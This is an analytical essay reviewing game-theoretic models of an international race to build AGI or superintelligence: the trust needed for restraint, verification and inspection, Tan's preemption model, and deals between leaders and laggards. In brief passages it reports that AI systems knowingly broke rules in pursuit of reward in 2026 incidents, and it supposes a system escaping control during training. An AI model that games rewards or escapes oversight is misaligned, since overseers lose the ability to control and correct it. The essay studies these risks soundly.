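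The advantage shrinks as AGI approaches. If h is 50%, the harm has to exceed 0.6, and as h nears 100% the threshold returns to 1.2. Slow detection has the same effect. If h is 10% and the cheat escapes notice for ten rounds, there is a 65% chance that AGI arrives before anyone responds, and the harm has to exceed 0.78. Abraham and colleagues assume that h stays the same whatever the countries do. If a secret programme made AGI arrive sooner, punishment would deter even less.

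Interim returns can weaken the agreement when AGI is far away. Abraham and colleagues show that if AGI is unlikely in any one round, countries can sustain the baseline pace as long as C is greater than M. But faster development also produces better products, so M could easily be larger. Suppose c is 1 and a country earns an extra 0.1 in each round it accelerates, whether or not the other does. The baseline pace then holds if h is 20% or 50%, but not if it is 10% or 90%. At 10%, the countries expect many profitable rounds before the danger arrives, and at 90%, the punishment would probably come too late.

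### What verification can do

A government can become more confident that its rival is showing restraint by monitoring it. Suppose it needs to be 71% sure and is only 60% sure. If its monitoring would catch half of all cheats and never gives a false alarm, finding no cheating raises its confidence to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%.

Monitoring also lowers the trust a government needs, because a government that learns early enough that its rival is racing can join the race instead of losing it. In the example with L at 50, a government that trusts a rival that races ends up 24 worse off. If it has a 50% chance of discovering the rival's programme in time to compete on equal terms, the expected loss is 12 and required trust falls from 71% to 55%. If the chance is 90%, required trust falls to 19%.

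Good monitoring could support restraint even when the chance of catastrophe is below the restraint threshold. If that chance is 5%, with W and L at 10 and D at 90, racing alone is worth 5 and a mutual race is worth −4.5. A side that races secretly therefore loses on average if its rival has a better than 53% chance of noticing in time to join in. Each side then has reason to hold back, even if it wouldn't do so voluntarily, as long as it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race and expects that cheating would probably lead to a mutual race.

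All of this depends on how much warning the monitoring gives, and Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about that. They wrote in December 2024 that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, filled with chips that outsiders could identify as meant for AI. Other countries could see the construction without inspectors, using "national technical means" such as satellites. A cheat would also have to get past whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. They think political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

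Monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what it is being used for. If one side broke a ban on new data centres above a certain size, the other would have a long warning, because construction is slow. There would be much less warning if the chips were already installed for commercial work, because their owner would only have to run a different program on them, and a satellite could not detect the change.

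Katzke and Futerman also suggest that little verification might be needed, because two states that could show each other they were reliably rational would know that neither had a reason to cheat. But racing is also rational for a state that expects its rival to race, so two perfectly rational states can remain stuck in a race for as long as each expects the other to continue.

### When inspection is itself a danger

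Even if monitoring works, a state may refuse it because inspectors would learn too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019) give this reason for the shortage of arms agreements in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but a state could remove the other side's fear by letting it look wherever it liked.

In Coe and Vaynman's main model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may respond by attacking or by arming too. An agreement has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state is better off complying. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. They show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

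The transparency requirement is a comparison of gains and losses. Arming costs the cheat k, succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and improves its position by V if it succeeds. If the other state finds out, the cheat loses the benefits of the agreement, which are worth at most S. Successful arming is immediately obvious, and monitoring detects an unfinished attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

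[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λV − k

Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10 and k is 1. The monitors then have to catch only 11% of unfinished attempts if V is 30, but 78% if V is 90. A technology expected to decide the balance of power permanently would therefore need very close monitoring, but the security requirement limits how close the monitoring can be. If adequate monitoring needs more openness than security allows, no agreement is possible.

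Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, the other state would learn of the cheating at once and respond exactly as it would have without an agreement. Neither state would be worse off for having signed, and both would save the cost of arming for as long as the agreement lasted. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's claim that breakout is too easy, because easy breakout alone does not rule out an agreement. But the argument works only if cheating is discovered immediately, and Aschenbrenner fears a delay of a few months.

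The paper's account of Iraq shows how the two requirements can conflict. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but checking this meant inspecting Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between the requirements. It is hard to be sure, since Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

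The paper's second case is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspaper reports were enough to check compliance. A factory that made civilian planes, however, could quickly switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have verified a limit on aircraft, and Britain did not want them to find out how far its stocks of war material had run down. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". The paper finds the same conflict between verification and secrecy in Cold War negotiations over nuclear inspections.

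### Battleships or aircraft factories?

Katzke and Futerman apply this theory to AI using two tests from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A technology is easier to control if outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and if it is not integrated into the economy and the armed forces. AI in general fails both tests. But Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would pass, because a project to build it would be unusually large and nobody depends on a system that doesn't exist yet. A government could protect most of its secrets by keeping military AI away from the data centres that inspectors visit.

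This seems too optimistic. A data centre is as hard to hide as an interwar battleship, but like an interwar aircraft factory it can switch from permitted to forbidden work without changing its appearance. How serious the problem is depends on what the agreement forbids. States could check a limit on the number or size of data centres largely from outside, which would reveal few secrets, but existing data centres could still train dangerous systems. A limit on what data centres train would cover that training, but inspectors would need access to the chips and software, which are also where the secrets are.

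An inspector who learned how a leading AI system was trained could help a rival catch up, and one who copied its weights (the numbers a system learns in training) would have the system itself. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any country could reliably keep its weights from foreign spies, even without admitting inspectors. Detailed knowledge of a site's layout and power supply would also help anyone who wanted to attack it.

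They reply that the benefits of a treaty are so large that states would accept a relatively high risk of exposing some secrets. Whether a government would do so depends on which loss it fears more. A few stolen secrets matter little by comparison if it mostly fears a shared catastrophe, but if it mostly fears defeat, the leak could help cause the very thing it fears. A high L therefore raises the trust that each side needs and also makes each side less willing to allow the inspections that would build that trust.

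One way out is to have monitors who report only whether a state is keeping to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that both sides trust to be impartial and discreet. A device attached to the chips might serve the same purpose if it reported only the size of each training run. Both governments would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the device and that it wasn't secretly reporting anything else.

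## Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

In the models so far, a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier by lowering both the restraint threshold and the trust each side needs in the other. The finance researcher David Tan reaches a different conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In his model, revised in May 2026, the size of the catastrophe does not affect when a side deploys its system, because a side that waits suffers just as much if its rival's system goes wrong.

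### The race to deploy first

Economists use models of this kind to study when firms adopt a new technology. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) gives a classic example. Adoption gets cheaper with time, so two firms would both like to wait. But the first to adopt earns a monopoly profit for a while, so each tries to move just before the other. This behavior, called preemption, pushes the first adoption earlier until being first is worth no more than being second.

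Tan replaces the firms with two states that could deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of a safe AGI, I is what the leader spends, S is the share of V that goes to the follower, and π is the chance that the system is safe, so π equals 1 − p. If the system is unsafe, both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

- (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I for the leader
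- SπV − (1 − π)D for the follower

Leading is better than following if the first amount is larger. Both contain the term (1 − π)D, so it cancels, and what remains is the preemption threshold:

V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose I = 10, S = 0.1 and π = 0.8. The threshold is then 10/(0.8 × 0.8), or 15.6, for any value of D. The table gives the payoffs when V = 100.

| | D = 500 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | −38 | −138 |
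| **Follower** | −92 | −192 |
| **Each state, if neither deploys** | 0 | 0 |

Doubling D costs each state another 100, so the leader is still 54 better off than the follower.

Although the size of the catastrophe cancels out, its probability still matters, because an unsafe system also destroys the prize. A riskier system is therefore worth less to the leader. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the preemption threshold rises from 15.6 to 25, which would make little difference to a state that values a safe AGI at 100.

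### The suicide region

A state without a rival would only ask whether deploying was better than doing nothing. The leader's payoff is above 0 if V passes what Tan calls the survival threshold:

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

With the same numbers, this threshold is 152.8 if D is 500 and 291.7 if D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the preemption threshold and the survival threshold the "suicide region". A state in this region expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if its rival deploys first.

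The region from the preemption threshold up to the survival threshold is 137 wide when D is 500 and 276 wide when D is 1,000. (Tan's paper prints the subtraction in the reverse order, which flips the sign, but he correctly concludes that the region grows.) So the worse the catastrophe would be, the wider the range of values at which states deploy at an expected loss. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan calls mutually assured destruction "merely a baseline condition" of the race.

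Tan says his result fits events in 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China sped up AI development while researchers were warning of extinction. This is weak evidence, because governments that didn't believe the warnings would have sped up too.

Tan's payoffs understate the pressure he describes. He writes that the loser forfeits its sovereignty, but in his equations a follower loses nothing if the leader's system is safe. If the follower lost L when defeated, the preemption threshold would fall to (I − πL)/((1 − 2S)π). In the example, the threshold would reach 0 when L was 12.5, and a state would then deploy a system of no value to itself just to avoid defeat.

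### The saviour premium

D cancels only if both systems are equally safe. Suppose a state thinks that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, and let S be 0. By leading instead of following, it gains

πV − I + (π − π′)D

where π′ is the chance that the rival's system is safe. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If D is 50, the premium is 5, and the preemption threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D is 100, the threshold is 0. A side that thinks itself the safer one therefore races harder the more it fears disaster.

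Grace's sprinter on the thin ice reasoned this way when he trusted himself to run more carefully than Bob. Tan attributes the same reasoning to the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, who has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, both have a reason to hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

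The premium also works in reverse. If D were 500, a state that gave its own system a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's 80% would have a threshold of 86, so it would often prefer to let the rival go first. Tan doesn't discuss this case, and few developers seem to think their own system is less safe than a rival's.

### Is there a second strike?

Hunter Ash also thinks deterrence fails for AI because a country can't build a superintelligence and keep it in reserve. Papenhausen quotes Ash as saying, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action."

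A country can't retaliate with a superintelligence it hasn't built, as Ash says, but it may still have nuclear weapons. In an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that even a state with a massive lead in AI could not fully impose its will on a rival that could still answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. In Tan's model, the follower would then keep more. If S rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the preemption threshold would rise from 15.6 to 62.5.

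Nobody knows whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, a question Goldstein and Salib (2025) also raise in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss the possibility that a superintelligence might locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that humans can judge. They compare humans considering the question to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

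A country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would have less reason to fear defeat by a rival. The danger of a shared accident would stay the same, because nuclear weapons can't deter an AI system that has escaped everyone's control.

### What Tan assumes about the rival

Tan compares leading with following, and a state becomes the follower only if its rival deploys. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015), a paper on the timing of investments, describes the same feature in other preemption games, where a firm that waits becomes the follower at once because its opponent moves "with certainty". This means that q, the probability that the rival holds back, is 0.

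Suppose instead that q is above 0. A state that waits gets 0 if the rival also waits and the follower's payoff if it doesn't. The state's chance of suffering the catastrophe is 1 − π if it deploys, but only (1 − q)(1 − π) if it waits. D no longer cancels, and deploying is the better choice only if

V > [I + q(1 − π)D] / [(1 − (2 − q)S)π]

This formula isn't in Tan's paper, but it follows from his payoffs. It gives his preemption threshold when q is 0 and his survival threshold when q is 1. The table shows the value that V must exceed for deployment to be the better choice, with I, S and π as before.

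| Probability that the rival holds back | D = 500 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 10% | 30.9 | 46.3 |
| 25% | 53.0 | 90.9 |
| 50% | 88.2 | 161.8 |
| 100% | 152.8 | 291.7 |

The size of the catastrophe makes a large difference in every row except the first, where it makes none. Similarly, in Papenhausen's game, D affects the choice between racing and restraint unless q is 0. In Tan's model, when V is 100, a state needs to be 59% sure of its rival if D is 500, but only 28% sure if D is 1,000.

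Tan's suicide region is a stag hunt. At V = 100 and D = 500, a state prefers to hold back if its rival does (0 against −38) and to deploy if its rival is about to (−38 against −92). This changes the meaning of his finding that the region grows with D. At V = 200, a leader that deploys gets 34 if D is 500, so it would deploy even if its rival held back. If D is 1,000, deploying gets it −66, so it would rather hold back if its rival did. The larger catastrophe moves the two states from a prisoner's dilemma into the suicide region, but it also makes mutual restraint an equilibrium.

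Doubt about whether the rival will deploy also limits the saviour premium. If a side puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% from its own deployment and 30% from its rival's, going first reduces the danger only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to deploy. If the rival is less likely than that to deploy, fear of the catastrophe gives even this side a reason to wait.

Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons has the same problem. He values waiting in a nuclear stand-off at about 0 because a state that waits survives, but that is true only if the other state waits too. In the AI race, he gives a state that waits the follower's payoff, which it receives only if the other state deploys. If the rival waits in both cases and S is 0, his formulas for the two thresholds are identical, and a worse disaster makes states more cautious in both. If the rival is certain to attack in both cases, a nuclear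 state may also do better by striking first, as in Papenhausen's payoffs for mutual assured destruction.

A state that expects −38 from deploying AI and 0 from mutual restraint has a reason to wait, if it expects its rival to wait too. This answers a possible reply from Tan, that nuclear states wait because they fear a second strike and nothing similar holds back a rival in AI. A second strike is still the more reliable deterrent, because its danger is easier to believe in.

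### A race already under way

Tan defends his assumption by arguing that the RAND model describes the time before a race begins, when countries can still choose whether to cooperate. His model starts with the race under way, when the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". If deployment is also the default, q is 0 and his conclusion follows.

But a rival that is speeding up its research still has to decide whether to take the final, dangerous step of deploying, and it would have the same reasons to hesitate as anyone else. The acceleration itself is also in some doubt, since Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

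Tan drops the assumption when he discusses monitoring. He writes that a state can go back to the survival threshold and put safety first, even in the suicide region, if inspections reliably show that its rival cannot deploy for a long time. The same should hold if the state is confident that its rival can deploy but has decided not to.

Earlier work on preemption also allows for restraint. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from going first is small enough, two firms can both adopt late in equilibrium, which is the best outcome they can share. Steg (2015), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, notes that mutual preemption destroys value and identifies neglected equilibria that may leave both firms better off. In Tan's suicide region, permanent restraint by both states is an equilibrium because a state that broke it would expect a negative payoff.

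Restraint may not be permanent. Tan assumes that safety research makes π rise over time. With V at 100 and D at 500, deploying becomes better than doing nothing once π passes about 86%. If both states expect to race at that point, each will want to deploy slightly before the other. Repeating this reasoning moves deployment earlier each time, so restraint could fail even in the present. This is a better argument for Tan's conclusion than the cancellation alone, because it doesn't simply assume that the rival will deploy. An agreement would have to cover both who holds back until the technology is safe enough to use and what happens after that.

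The size of the catastrophe, D, can still matter. D cancels when a state compares leading and following at the same moment, but not when it compares deploying now with deploying more safely later. Suppose a state knows that its rival will certainly deploy in a year, when π, the probability of avoiding catastrophe, will have risen from 0.8 to 0.9. If D is 500, the state gets −38 by deploying now and −41 by waiting, so it deploys. If D is 1,000, it gets −138 by deploying now and −91 by waiting, so it waits.

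### When the loser's system is dangerous too

A state may also have a reason to hold back even when its rival is certain to race, if both states' systems would be dangerous. Papenhausen mentioned this possibility to a reader but gave no figures, and the calculation that follows is not his.

Suppose that each side's system is a separate gamble with probability p of causing the catastrophe, and that the loser's system can cause it even after the other side has won. If both sides race, they are safe only if both systems are safe, which has a probability of (1 − p)². When W and L are equal, the chances of winning and losing safely cancel out, and a side facing a racing rival gets:

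- −(1 − p)L − pD if it holds back
- −[1 − (1 − p)²]D if it races too

If the side joins the race, it avoids an expected loss of (1 − p)L from defeat but adds p(1 − p) to the probability of catastrophe. Holding back is therefore better if pD is greater than L. If W and L are both 1, pD has to exceed 1.

If the loser's system is as dangerous as the winner's and D is 9W, holding back is better than joining a racing rival when p is above 11%. Since the restraint threshold is 10%, the game would be a stag hunt between 10% and 11% and a harmony game above that, where neither side would need trust or a treaty to hold back. In the earlier example, with W and L at 10, D at 90 and p at 20%, joining a racing rival gave −18 and holding back gave −26. If the loser's system is equally dangerous, joining gives −32.4, so holding back is better.

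The result is much weaker if the loser might never finish its system. p has to exceed 22% if the loser has only a 50% chance of finishing, and 44% if it has a 25% chance. Fear of defeat also matters again. If L is five times W, p has to exceed 43% even when the loser is certain to finish.

The more decisive the winner's advantage, the less likely the loser is to finish its own system. Papenhausen's basic model assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one, and Tan expects the winner to dominate everyone else. If they are right, the second gamble never happens. But a system could escape during training or testing, before either side has won, and in a close race two dangerous systems might exist at almost the same time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that a loser might keep building and that this would change the danger, but does not model it.

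That model gives another reason to hold back when a rival is racing. A side that pauses puts safety first but can still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. Suppose the sides are equally matched, the winner takes everything, and a racing side's system has a 15% chance of causing the catastrophe. If the side that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning, pausing is the better choice under the paper's formulas once the catastrophe is about nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. This reason doesn't apply to a side that has agreed to build nothing, because it can't win.

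### Warning shots

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race, although some people expect one to frighten governments into cooperating, much as the Chernobyl accident showed the dangers of nuclear power. His examples include a stock market crash caused by a trading system and a power grid that cuts off hospitals to balance its load. He expects such a disaster to raise each side's estimate of D, which cancels out. If each side thought itself safer than its rival, the higher estimate would also increase the saviour premium and speed both sides up. In his view, a disaster would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

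This prediction also depends on q being 0. In the example with V at 100, doubling D cuts the required trust from 59% to 28%. A disaster that both governments could see might also raise q, since each would know the other had been frightened too. Rendall and colleagues cite the AI incidents of 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, but those incidents were mild compared with the disasters Tan has in mind.

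A disaster could still make matters worse if one government blamed the other's carelessness and became more convinced that it had to finish first. Restraint would be more likely after an accident whose cause both sides understood and which could have happened to either.

### Liability and shared prizes

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to impose a cost on the leader alone, so that it doesn't cancel. Anyone who wanted to deploy AGI would first have to post collateral, which they would lose if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that collateral of 2D would make the leader as cautious as a planner who counted both sides' losses. With S at 0 and D at 500, the collateral would be 1,000, and the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 262.5. He concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin but argues that smaller amounts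 would still help.

The collateral required depends on when the leader forfeits it. In Tan's equations, the leader forfeits it only if its system is unsafe, but in his description, the leader forfeits it for any uncertified deployment, even a safe one. Under the rule he describes, collateral of 2(1 − π)D, or 200, would be enough. That is still an impossible sum if D is extinction, and no authority could collect it from the United States or China without their consent.

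His other proposal is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an advance commitment to distribute the profits from AGI. If the follower received half, nobody would gain by being first. The share that closes the suicide region is slightly smaller:

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example, this comes to 47.6% if D is 500 and 48.8% if D is 1,000. Both sides would have to believe that the winner would give up almost half of what it had won.

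Unlike liability, a promise to share would reduce the fear of defeat. But if the winner dominated everyone else, as Tan expects, nobody could make it keep that promise. The loser could more easily enforce the promise if it still had some power over the winner, such as a working nuclear deterrent, but then the winner would not have taken everything.

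## Unequal sides and more than two players

Most of the calculations so far treat the two sides as equals, but in a real race one side is usually ahead. The laggard has more to gain by speeding up than the leader does, so a danger that restrains the leader may not restrain the laggard.

### When one side is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, an unreviewed May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and six co-authors, argues that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Two of the co-authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

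In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses can still win, and its system is then perfectly safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that its system causes the catastrophe. The model has four other variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the frontrunner's lead. It is 0 if the sides are equal.
- The winner's advantage, written here as v, is how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − v, so if v is 1 the winner takes everything.
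- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far the better-placed side can count on winning.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence. A catastrophe is worth −C to both sides.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one of them races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^b, where b = 0.15/σ. Comparing the payoffs gives four thresholds:

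- The frontrunner pauses if the laggard pauses when C ≥ (v/0.15)(1 − e^(−b))(1 − P) − 1
- The frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races when C ≥ (0.85v/0.15)(e^b − 1)(1 − P) − 1
- The laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses when C ≥ (v/0.15)(1 − e^(−b))P − 1
- The laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races when C ≥ (0.85v/0.15)(e^b − 1)P − 1

The paper names four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, the only equilibrium is for both to pause. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, both may pause or both may race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to race.

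Suppose the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If the sides are equal, P is 50% and both have the same thresholds. Each side pauses if the other pauses when C is above about 1.6, and pauses whatever the other does when C is above about 8.9. The outcome is therefore Preemption when C is below 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9.

If the gap is 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both sides move at the same pace. Racing against a paused laggard would raise this only to 97%, which is never worth a 15% risk of catastrophe. The laggard's chance would rise from 12% to 38% if it raced alone. Once C passes about 1.4, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races against a paused frontrunner until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values the outcome is Subversion, and above 3.6 mutual restraint is the only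 equilibrium. Until C reached 16.4, the laggard would still race if the frontrunner did, but it can see that the frontrunner has no reason to race.

The table shows how the size of the lead changes the prospects for restraint.

| Capability gap | Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if C is above | It is the only equilibrium if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
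| 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

A lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. If C is 2, equal sides could agree to hold back, but a laggard 0.2 behind would race. If C is 5, equal sides might still race out of mistrust, but with a gap of 0.2 they would hold back. Even Subversion, where only the laggard races, is safer than a mutual race. At a gap of 0.2, the chance of catastrophe is just under 6% under Subversion and 15% if both race.

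When v is 1, C is the distance from catastrophe to defeat divided by the distance from defeat to victory. In the earlier example, with W and L at 10 and D at 90, C is 80/20, or 4. Equal sides are then in a stag hunt, as they were in Papenhausen's model at the same level of danger. If L rises to 50, C falls to about 0.7 and both sides race, so the fear of defeat matters here, as it did in the RAND model.

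Less hostile rivals can stop sooner. If v falls from 1 to 0.7, the laggard at a gap of 0.2 pauses once C passes 2.2 instead of 3.6. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard's abilities are limited, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

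The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations one side always builds it. A higher σ means that a small lead or a burst of speed matters less, which makes racing less tempting. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal sides from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. In data covering more than 2,700 of them, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. But they were estimating the danger from advanced AI as a whole, and the figure in the model should cover only the extra danger from racing. A side in the model gains speed only by giving up safety, so a smaller risk also means a smaller head start. With 5% instead of 15%, the thresholds for equal sides would be 2.9 and 5.2.

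### Letting the laggard catch up

The frontrunner in that model pauses because it will probably win anyway, but a frontrunner might also pause knowing that it will lose its lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

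Suppose a firm going at full speed adds 20% a year to its own profits and takes 10% a year from its rival's. Safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the risk of disaster is the same however far a firm gets ahead of safety research. Under the paper's formulas, two equal firms can't keep to the safe pace if that risk is below 5% a year. Between 5% and 10%, they may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 10%, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

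In the middle range, a leader may slow to the safe pace while the follower catches up, if it expects both to keep to that pace afterwards. If it expects the follower to keep racing, it would only lose its lead by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing such a rival prefers to race, though by less than 2%. A leader that is already far ahead of safety research also keeps racing, because it would give up too much growth by waiting.

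In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower does no harm by hurrying, because only the most advanced system creates danger. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that a follower who cuts corners may win with an unsafe system. Their assumption seems more realistic when the follower is close to the frontier, while Fudenberg and Koh's seems more realistic when the follower is repeating work that the leader has already done safely.

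### Paying the laggard to stop

A frontrunner might do better to compensate the laggard for pausing. At a gap of 0.2 and with C at 3, the laggard gets 0.12 if both pause and 0.15 if it races alone. Racing therefore gains the laggard only 0.03 but lowers the frontrunner's payoff by 0.43, so a transfer anywhere between those amounts would leave both better off.

Money is a poor way for a frontrunner to induce a laggard to stop racing. If the payments are spread over time, the frontrunner has no reason to continue them once the laggard can no longer catch up, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. A single large payment is no better, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft marked as preliminary, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the frontrunner provide technology instead. They take the idea from the nuclear non-proliferation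 treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

In one model, two states do research that brings everyday benefits and may eventually produce a transformative AI. The first state to get there gains a lasting advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both. Under a deal between them, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one. The gap between them stays the same, so the laggard could resume the race if the leader stopped sharing, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

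Whether the deal works depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept a deal or drop out without one. If the benefits are larger and the stakes of the final race are high, the deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to try to win, and a leader three or more ahead prefers to keep its discoveries to itself, so the deal works only when the gap is two. If the everyday benefits are very large, the deal doesn't work at any gap.

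Stafford and Trager find that such deals can hold even when monitoring is imperfect, which makes them more practical than many alternatives. But only the laggard holds back. The leader continues towards transformative AI and is certain to reach it first, so the laggard has to accept the defeat it fears in return for a share of the benefits along the way. The deal roughly halves the number of accidents by stopping one of two research programmes. This helps if accidents are limited and frequent, but much less if the leader's final system could kill everyone.

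### When only one side is afraid

Roussel and colleagues give both sides the same C and list unequal beliefs as a subject for later work. But the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven points out in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the paper, that states act on the danger they perceive. The outcome can depend on which side is more afraid. At a gap of 0.2, both sides pause if the frontrunner puts C at 2 and the laggard puts it at 5. If those beliefs are swapped, the laggard races.

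Beliefs about probability can differ even more. Suppose two equal sides each have W and L at 10 and D at 90, so the simple threshold is 10% for both. Side A thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and side B thinks it is 2%. The table gives the payoffs as each side sees its own.

| | A, at 20% | B, at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both restrain** | 0 | 0 |
| **It races alone** | −10 | 8 |
| **It restrains, rival races** | −26 | −11.6 |
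| **Both race** | −18 | −1.8 |

B races whatever A does. A would like to hold back, but it races too because it knows B will. A's fear doesn't change the outcome, even if A is right about the danger.

B still prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race (0 against −1.8), because neither side can expect to gain from a race between equals. It would therefore sign an agreement but be tempted to cheat. If A would join the race as soon as it caught B cheating, the agreement would deter B only if A had more than an 82% chance of catching it in time. A needs no such deterrent, so inspectors would have to concentrate on B, the less worried side.

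A could also try to persuade B that the danger is greater. They don't have to agree on how likely the catastrophe is, because each only needs to be above its own threshold. To raise B's estimate from 2% to 10%, A needs evidence that would be about 5.4 times as likely if the catastrophe were coming as if it weren't. But at 10%, B would still have to be certain of A's restraint. At 15%, B would need only 63% trust, but raising its estimate from 2% to 15% would take evidence with a ratio of 8.6.

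A warning from a rival is rarely that strong. A gains if B stops, so A might give the warning whether or not it was true. If B thinks that A would certainly warn of a real danger, and would also warn half the time when there was none, the warning raises B's estimate of the chance of danger only from 2% to 3.9%. Companies have a similar motive. One reason they disclose research results, according to *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), is the hope that risk-averse competitors will drop out.

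B would have more reason to believe an experiment that its own scientists could repeat. The experiment would also have to show that such systems are dangerous whoever builds them, because evidence that A was careless would only add to B's saviour premium.

Another drawback of sharing evidence of danger is that it reveals how advanced a state is, since the most advanced systems probably provide the best evidence. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states that trade safety against performance and may or may not know each other's capabilities. In the model, revealing capabilities reduces competition if states find they are far apart, but intensifies it if they find they are close.

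Roussel's model gives the same mixed result. If C is 5, two states that discover a gap of 0.2 have no reason to race, but two that discover they are equal are in a stag hunt and may race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, which fits the effect of a low σ. Openness about danger is therefore safer than openness about capability, but the two may be hard to separate.

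### More than two players

The two-sided models leave out other states and companies that might build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues defend the simplification on the grounds that computing power and talent are highly concentrated, but they expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. If the players decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back falls as their number grows.

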